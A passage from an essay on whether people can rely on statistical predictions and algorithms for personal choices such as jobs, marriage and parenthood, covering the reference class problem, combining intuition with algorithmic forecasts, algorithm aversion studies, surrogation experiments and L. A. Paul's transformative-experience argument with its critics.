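| Group the nurse belongs to | Past cases | Glad they left | 95% margin of error |
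|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses who left | 4,000 | 70% | ±1 point |
| Those in their thirties | 1,100 | 66% | ±3 points |
| Those who moved to a clinic | 600 | 75% | ±3 points |
| Those in their thirties who moved to a clinic | 150 | 72% | ±7 points |
| The same, after months of bad sleep | 12 | 50% | ±28 points |

All five rates apply to her, and nothing about her makes one of them the single right one. This is the reference class problem. The last group resembles her most, but 12 cases provide very little evidence. The first group gives a precise rate, but that rate is less specific to her.

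She doesn't have to choose just one group. Statisticians often pull the rate in a small group towards the rate in a larger one, as if the small group contained *k* extra cases from the larger group:

estimate = (*n* × small group's rate + *k* × larger group's rate) / (*n* + *k*),

where *n* is the number of cases in the small group. With *k* set at 50, her estimate is (12 × 50% + 50 × 72%) / 62 = 68%. If the small group had 500 cases and the same rate, the estimate would be 52%. The right *k* depends on how much such groups really differ. A value of 50 suits groups whose true rates typically vary by about 6 percentage points, and developers can check the choice with a held-out test.

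Even with the formula, she can pick the comparison group that supports the choice she already prefers. If she wants to leave, she can cite the 75% rate among nurses who moved to clinics, and if she is afraid to leave, she can cite the 50% rate. She should therefore decide which facts matter before she looks at the rates.

Developers make similar choices when they build a model, and equally good choices can produce different forecasts for the same person. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict admission to a selective American university. The models used the same facts about applicants but were trained on slightly different past data. They were about equally accurate, yet they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Some of those applicants may have moved only to the next tenth, but a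 small difference between two forecasts is clearly a weak reason to choose one option over another. If the program gives the clinic 6.8 and the hospital 6.7, the nurse can choose whichever she prefers and expect to lose little.

### What intuition can add

Overruling the program means throwing its forecast away. The nurse could instead combine it with her own. Let *a* be the program's validity, *b* the validity of her intuition, and *c* the correlation between the two forecasts. The best weighted combination has a validity of

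√[(*a*² + *b*² − 2*abc*) / (1 − *c*²)].

If the program has a validity of 0.3, her intuition has a validity of 0.2, and the two correlate at 0.2, the best weighted combination has a validity of √(0.106 / 0.96) = 0.33. With both forecasts on the same scale, that combination gives the program a little under twice as much weight as her intuition. If she replaces the program's answer with her own, validity falls to 0.2.

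By the earlier gain formula, with five job offers whose quality has a standard deviation of one point, she would gain about 0.04 points by adding her intuition to the program's recommendation instead of using the program alone. She would lose 0.12 points, about three times as much, if she replaced the recommendation with her intuition.

The gain depends heavily on how much the two forecasts overlap.

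| Correlation between the forecasts | Validity with the best weights | Validity with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Her intuition adds information only if *b* is greater than *a* × *c*. At a correlation of 0.67, the two are equal and the best weight for her intuition is zero. This could happen if her feeling about each job came mostly from its pay and hours, which the program already uses. Her dread of night shifts adds more if the form doesn't ask about it. She probably doesn't know any of these correlations, but equal weights do almost as well as the best ones when the overlap is small.

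People seem to be bad at allowing for overlap between an algorithm's advice and what they already know. A working paper by Agarwal and three colleagues, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information and failed to account for the correlation between the two. The researchers concluded that unless these errors could be corrected, it was usually best to give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the value of AI advice as depending on what it adds to the person's existing knowledge.

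### When people and programs decide together

The calculation assumes that someone applies the weights consistently, but most people combine forecasts in their heads. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or the AI, whichever was better alone.

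When the person outperformed the AI, the two combined did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone. When the AI outperformed the person, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. For example, people who can hardly tell fake reviews from real ones also can't tell which of the AI's verdicts are wrong. Someone choosing a spouse or a career has had little practice at making that choice, so she may also be poor at judging when to overrule a recommendation.

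In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The nurse would use a program the same way. Losses were typical in tasks that required choosing among fixed options. Few of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task.

Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination did better when people and AI divided the work, although this comparison is between different studies, which may differ in other ways.

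The shortfall may be somewhat exaggerated. Researchers identify the better performer after seeing both results, so the winner's curse will make it look slightly better than it is. A person facing a decision also may not know in advance whether she or the program is better. And these experiments mostly use tasks that can be scored immediately, but nobody can judge a career choice that quickly.

People may not make good use of private information, even though it should give them an advantage. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) describes an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products. They could see an algorithm's forecasts, and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average the algorithm's forecast with their own, using the same weight whether or not they had this information.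 This increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

A person who simply averages the program's prediction with their own ignores how strong their reasons for disagreeing are. Suppose the program predicts that the nurse's satisfaction at the clinic will be 6.8, and she has a vague feeling that it will be 5. Averaging gives 5.9, which is a large change to base on a vague feeling. If she instead learns that the clinic is moving all its staff to night shifts, and she knows from experience that this would put her at about 3, averaging gives 4.9, which is much too high. The South Korean pension savers who moved about halfway towards an AI's advice may have made the same mistake.

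Telling people which facts the algorithm used cut their error by 25% in a second experiment. In a third, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information cut their error by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports a similar approach, which is to ask people how far their private information should shift the algorithm's forecast. This gives more accurate results than asking for their own forecast, because people add random error whenever they reprocess facts the algorithm already has. So the nurse should start at 6.8 and ask only how much the night shifts change it.

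### Whether people accept the advice

People can misuse good advice or refuse it altogether. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies testing whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes puts people off using it. In the first, 361 people used application data to forecast how well business students had done. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 students alongside the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

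In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, a forecasting model was more accurate than people. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat a human forecaster. The researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, and compare it to a driver who forgives herself for picking a slow route but stops trusting her satnav after it makes the same mistake.

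People are much more willing to use an algorithm when they have a little control over its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast pupils' percentile ranks on a maths test, with the option of using a model whose forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% chose it when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. People who could make changes earned more because they relied on the model more.

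People who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles changed them by only 4.7 on average. In another study, the size of the permitted adjustment didn't affect how many people chose the model. People seem to want some control over the forecasts, even if it is small.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference: people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from another person. But they measured how much weight people gave the advice, so people could follow it in part. In the main 2015 studies, people had to choose between the model and themselves, and aversion grew when they saw the model err. The two findings are compatible because someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still refuse to let it replace their own judgment.

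Later research suggests that whether people prefer AI also depends on the type of decision. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, co-author Jackson Lu explains that people prefer AI only when they both think it more capable than humans and see no need for a personal approach. Most people probably want a personal approach to marriage or a career, so they may resist a formula there even when it is accurate. A chatbot's replies can feel personal, which might help explain why so many people say they follow its advice.

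Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a slight average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations across 440 results, though it varied with the setting and is changing quickly. A person's attitude can also change as they keep using the same program. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite evidence that an algorithm's early mistakes make people rely on it less later, but only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with such changes.

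Professionals may barely respond to a score. For each of 19,545 applications, Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of their two models' scores to show admissions officers. Showing the more favourable score did not noticeably raise an applicant's chance of admission. This protected applicants from an arbitrary difference between models, but the result would have been the same if officers had ignored useful scores.

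Letting people make small adjustments may persuade them to use a program, but a strict limit would stop them from correcting the forecast enough in a true broken-leg case. Under a half-point limit, for example, a nurse who learned that the clinic was about to close could barely change its forecast. A program could instead allow small adjustments freely and larger ones when the user names the missing fact. Its developers could then follow up on those cases and, if the same fact was often decisive, add a question about it to the form.

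## Can other people's experience show what a person will value?

A program can predict the nurse's satisfaction from other nurses' reports only if their experience is a guide to hers. Many people doubt that others' experience applies to them, particularly for choices as personal as marriage or parenthood. The simplest test of whether it does is surrogation, which means relying on the report of someone who has already had the experience.

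### A stranger's rating

In 2009 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues sent 33 female students each on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Some of the women first saw the man's photograph and a short profile with his age, height, home town and favourite film, book and food. Others saw only another student's rating, from 1 to 100, of her own date with him. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, and rated it afterwards. Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009) reports that the prediction errors were 49% smaller with the other student's rating than with the photograph and profile.

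National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that even afterwards, 75% of the women still thought the profile would have given them the better forecast of the date they had just been on, and 84% thought so about a future date with another man. Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) adds that both groups said they would strongly prefer to see the photograph and profile of their next date.

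A second experiment, with 88 students, had a similar result. The students wrote a story and predicted how they would feel if a peer read it and decided they had an unflattering personality type. Those who knew only how another student had reacted made errors 63% smaller than those who read descriptions of the types.

The speed-dating result rests on only 25 women's predictions, according to the study's abstract, reprinted by Bownds (2009) in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*. The other eight women presumably went first and supplied the ratings. Everyone also saw both kinds of information before the date. A high rating from a stranger may have put a woman in a good mood, which would make the rating look more accurate than it was.

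It is also unclear how much the ratings revealed about each man. The women who relied on profiles enjoyed their dates more than they had predicted, so they may have been too pessimistic about speed dates in general. A rating of a different man might have corrected their pessimism almost as well, and a comparison group who saw such a rating would have helped test this.

### From five minutes to a marriage

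A single rating per man can predict only what women's reactions to him have in common, not how well he suits a particular woman. A five-minute conversation also doesn't show how two people will handle debts or illness. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about choosing a spouse, though it suggests that people trust profiles too much.

Gilbert himself wavered on this when Time interviewed him. He first said that only someone who had already been married to the same partner could really help, but then doubted even that, because he behaves differently with his present wife than he did with his first. He then laughed and said he was almost certainly falling for the biases he studies.

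Jobs and neighbourhoods suit surrogation better, because many people experience the same night shifts or the same commute. Gilbert and his colleagues accept that it beats imagination only when people differ fairly little and imagination is fairly inaccurate. If satisfaction varies across people with a standard deviation of *s*, and someone uses the average report of *n* randomly chosen people as her forecast, then

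expected squared error = *s*² × (1 + 1/*n*).

For the earlier nurses, *s* was about 1.8 points. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 2.5 points with one report, 1.9 with ten and 1.8 with a thousand. If the nurse's imagination is typically off by 2 points, she should trust it over one stranger's report but not over ten. Asking more people can't bring the error below 1.8 points, but asking people who resemble her can. Statistical prediction is largely a systematic way of doing that.

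To compare two jobs, she should look for someone who has done both. If she asks one nurse at the hospital and another at the clinic, the gap between their ratings may only show that one nurse is more cheerful. Under the earlier assumptions, random differences between the nurses would give that gap a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If a nurse who has worked at both places rates them, her cheerfulness affects both ratings, which reduces the standard deviation to 1.4 points. *Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) reports that asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend, so the nurse doesn't have to be someone she knows.

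In real life, people usually know something about the event as well as how others felt about it. In *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) asked 591 people, nearly all students, how happy they would be after a year with a chronic illness. Some read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Others learned only that ten people with an unnamed condition rated their happiness at an average of 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 9. A third group got both.

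People who read only the description of dialysis predicted the least happiness. Those who saw only the patients' rating predicted the most, though they still expected to be less happy than the patients. Those who had both made predictions in between, so knowing about the dialysis made them discount what the patients reported. Changing the number of patients in later studies didn't alter this. A nurse who reads that most people like the clinic, and then pictures its windowless staff room, may discount their opinion in the same way.

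### What nobody can know beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices defeat this kind of forecasting. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) made the argument well known, and Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, works it out for the decision to have a first child. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Having a first child is unlike anything a person has experienced, so she can't know beforehand what it will be like for her.
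2. It may also change her deeply, including what she cares about most.
3. People usually decide whether to have a child by thinking about what it would be like for them, and believe that they should.
4. To choose rationally in this way, a person must give each outcome at least a rough value, weight the values by probability and take the option with the highest expected value.
5. Someone who can't know what an outcome will be like has no rational basis for giving it a value.
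6. So nobody can rationally choose to have a first child, or to stay childless, because of what she thinks parenthood would be like.

To support the first point, Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Until then, Paul argues, she can't tell whether she will find it joyful or frightening, or how intense the feeling will be. Babysitting doesn't put a future parent in a much better position than Mary's, because caring for someone else's child is too different from caring for one's own.

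The conclusion doesn't depend on the second point. Tasting Vegemite for the first time also teaches people something they couldn't have known, but parenthood matters more because it can change the rest of a person's life.

Rules for choosing without knowing how likely each outcome is don't solve the problem either. One such rule is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but Paul points out that a person would still have to judge how bad each option's worst outcome would be.

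Paul accepts some uncomfortable consequences. If someone can't have children and is deeply sad because of what she imagines she is missing, her sadness is not rational on this view, though Paul does not call it wrong or blameworthy.

### Knowing the value without the feeling

The fifth step most needs defending. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reject it in *Expecting the Unexpected* because a person can estimate how much she will value an experience without knowing what it is like. Most people have never been tortured, but they can rationally refuse to be tortured for a few dollars.

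Their main example is a fairground closet that gives visitors an experience almost nobody has had before. Thousands have gone in, and all of them greatly valued it. Mary doesn't know what happens inside, but she has excellent reason to enter. She can also use mixed reports to estimate how likely she is to have each reaction. If half of those who try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, she should give each reaction a 50% chance.

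A person can also watch how other people behave, or reason from experiences that are partly similar. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some evidence about how he would value being a parent, even if he doesn't know what it is like.

Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would rule out rational choice in far too many cases. If Mary accepts a first date, it has a small chance of eventually leading to parenthood. On Paul's argument, she could not put a value on that outcome, so she could not decide rationally whether to go. The same problem would arise for nearly every decision, since nearly all have some chance of leading to a new experience.

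This reply seems to answer the argument as stated. Parenthood still poses difficulties because reports about it conflict and preferences change, but Dougherty and colleagues argue that these are familiar problems for any theory of decisions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* summarises a further doubt about the reports, raised by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't know that her own chance is 50%. This is the reference class problem again. It limits what she can know, but she can still make a reasonable estimate from the information she has, as the nurse did.

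### Whose values should count?

Reports that show how people feel after a change may still be the wrong guide if the change altered what those people wanted. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of Paul (2014), all of a person's friends have become vampires and say they love it. Paul is suspicious of relying on their word alone, because they now have a vampire's preferences.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person in such cases should compare the options by a weighted average of how much her past, present and future selves value them. Suppose a woman now values life as a parent at 4 out of 10 and life without children at 7. If she had a child, she would come to value being a parent at 8. If she didn't, she would still value her childless life at 7. With equal weight on her present and future selves, parenthood scores 6 and childlessness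 7. Parenthood scores higher only if her present self gets less than a quarter of the weight.

Other parents' reports can help her estimate the 8, but she can't learn from them how much weight to give the present and the future. Giving the future a large weight would favour any change that makes people easy to please, including a vampire's bite, while giving the present a large weight would stop her from ever taking up something she would have to learn to love. The calculation also assumes that a parent's 8 and a childless person's 8 mean the same thing.

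### Deciding by data alone

Paul accepts that people can learn something from data and other people's advice, but she objects to relying on them alone. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one simply because, according to the statistics, she will be better off without one. Paul finds this bizarre, since Sally's own feelings about children play no part in her decision.

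The evidence is part of what is wrong with Sally's choice. Paul cites surveys in which parents with children at home are, on average, less satisfied with life than people without, though she calls the findings mixed and controversial. Such surveys compare people who made different choices, so they have the selection problem described earlier. They also average over parents who longed for children and parents who didn't. A rule could include Sally's lifelong wish, as models in the Dutch birth-prediction contest included people's plans.

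If a much better rule took her wish into account and still predicted that she would be happier without a child, Dougherty and colleagues would say that by following it she would only be revising her belief about what would satisfy her. They distinguish between deciding by imagining your own future and deciding in order to satisfy your own preferences. They think only the second has anything to do with authenticity, and data can be very useful for it.

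This seems right as long as Sally chooses the goal. If she wants to raise a child even if it makes her somewhat less happy, a forecast of happiness doesn't answer her question, and a program that treats it as the answer makes part of the decision for her. *Should You Outsource Important Life Decisions to Algorithms?* (Boyd, 2022) gives an example from Mappiness, a project that used an app to ask people at random moments what they were doing and how happy they felt. Reading a book scored well below gambling, but few readers would conclude that they should gamble more.

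Paul suggests choosing according to whether one wants to discover who one will become. That may help someone choose between a new life and a familiar one, but it helps less when both options are new, as in a choice between having a child and emigrating alone. Someone who wants to make the discovery also has good reason to ask how often it goes badly.

### When standards change

Changed values also make it hard to tell whether advice has worked. Walsh and Ayton treated the kidney patients' average of 6.5 as the best estimate of how happy the students would be with the disease. The patients may have been that happy, because people adapt to illness more than they expect. But they may also have come to use the scale differently, so that 6.5 meant "good for someone on dialysis", or they may have stopped wanting to do things they no longer could.

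Walsh and Ayton say that by comparing different groups, they avoided the problem of people reinterpreting the scale. It is hard to see how, since the patients had lived with the disease for at least a year before giving their ratings and could have reinterpreted the scale in that time.

The same problem could mislead a program that advises nurses. Suppose a nurse's satisfaction equals 5 plus the gap between how good her job is and how good she expects it to be. The hospital job is worth 7 and she expects 6, so she reports a satisfaction of 6. The clinic job is worth only 5, but after two years there she would expect only 3, so she would report 7. The program recommends the clinic, although it is the worse job by her current standards.

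A randomised trial would reach the same result, because the two groups' standards can still diverge after random assignment. If people adapt to whatever they choose, later ratings may also fail to show real differences between options.

Researchers can reduce the problem by asking nurses what they care about before they decide whether to move, and then recording facts that don't depend on a rating scale, such as hours of sleep, night shifts worked and evenings with friends. They can also ask nurses who moved to rate both jobs on the same day, though memories of the old job will have faded. If the clinic does better by the nurses' old standards as well as their new ones, the case for moving is much stronger.

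A change of standards isn't always a distortion. A nurse who gives up her ambition to run a ward may have resigned herself to less, or she may have realized that she wanted the job only to impress her father. Her score would rise in either case. An interview might reveal which happened, but she may not be sure herself.

### Marrying the highest score

Some people would object to choosing a spouse by algorithm even if the forecast were perfect. Boyd bases his version of the objection on the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. Williams says that if the man saves his wife both because she is his wife and because a calculation favours it, he has had "one thought too many". Boyd argues that a partner would likewise hope to have been chosen for reasons that have nothing to do with an algorithm.

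The objection is strongest against someone who treats the score itself as the reason. Suppose Tom marries Mia because she scored 94 and the next woman scored 91. He would seem to have the same reason to leave her if he met a woman who scored 96, and few people would want a marriage like that.

But a score can influence a choice without being the reason for it. If an app introduces Tom to Mia because of her score, and he marries her because she is funny and kind to him, she has little to complain about. Friends who introduce couples also act on a guess about who will get along. An unfavorable forecast might also lead Tom to notice that they fight about money every week, and the fights would then be his reason for waiting. The objection matters much less for a job and hardly at all for insurance, since an insurer has little reason to care why Ruth picked its plan.

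In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout argue that people should judge a way of reasoning mainly by how reliably it reaches true answers across many problems, while also considering the effort it takes and the importance of the problems. They draw on the research that began with Meehl to argue that if a simple formula predicts better than careful reflection, relying on the formula is better reasoning, even though it may feel shallow.

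The two views conflict less than they appear to, because Bishop and Trout address what to believe, while Boyd addresses why to act. Tom can accept the most reliable forecast of whether his marriage will last and still marry for love. If the forecast is bad, he may decide that the risk is worth taking, but being in love gives him no good reason to believe that the risk is lower.

By Bishop and Trout's own standard, nobody should yet rely on a matching score to choose a spouse, since no trial has shown that such scores lead to better marriages. A formula is also reliable only for the particular outcome it predicts. Even if it predicted people's later ratings very accurately, Sally or the nurse would still have to decide whether those ratings measure what she wants from her life.
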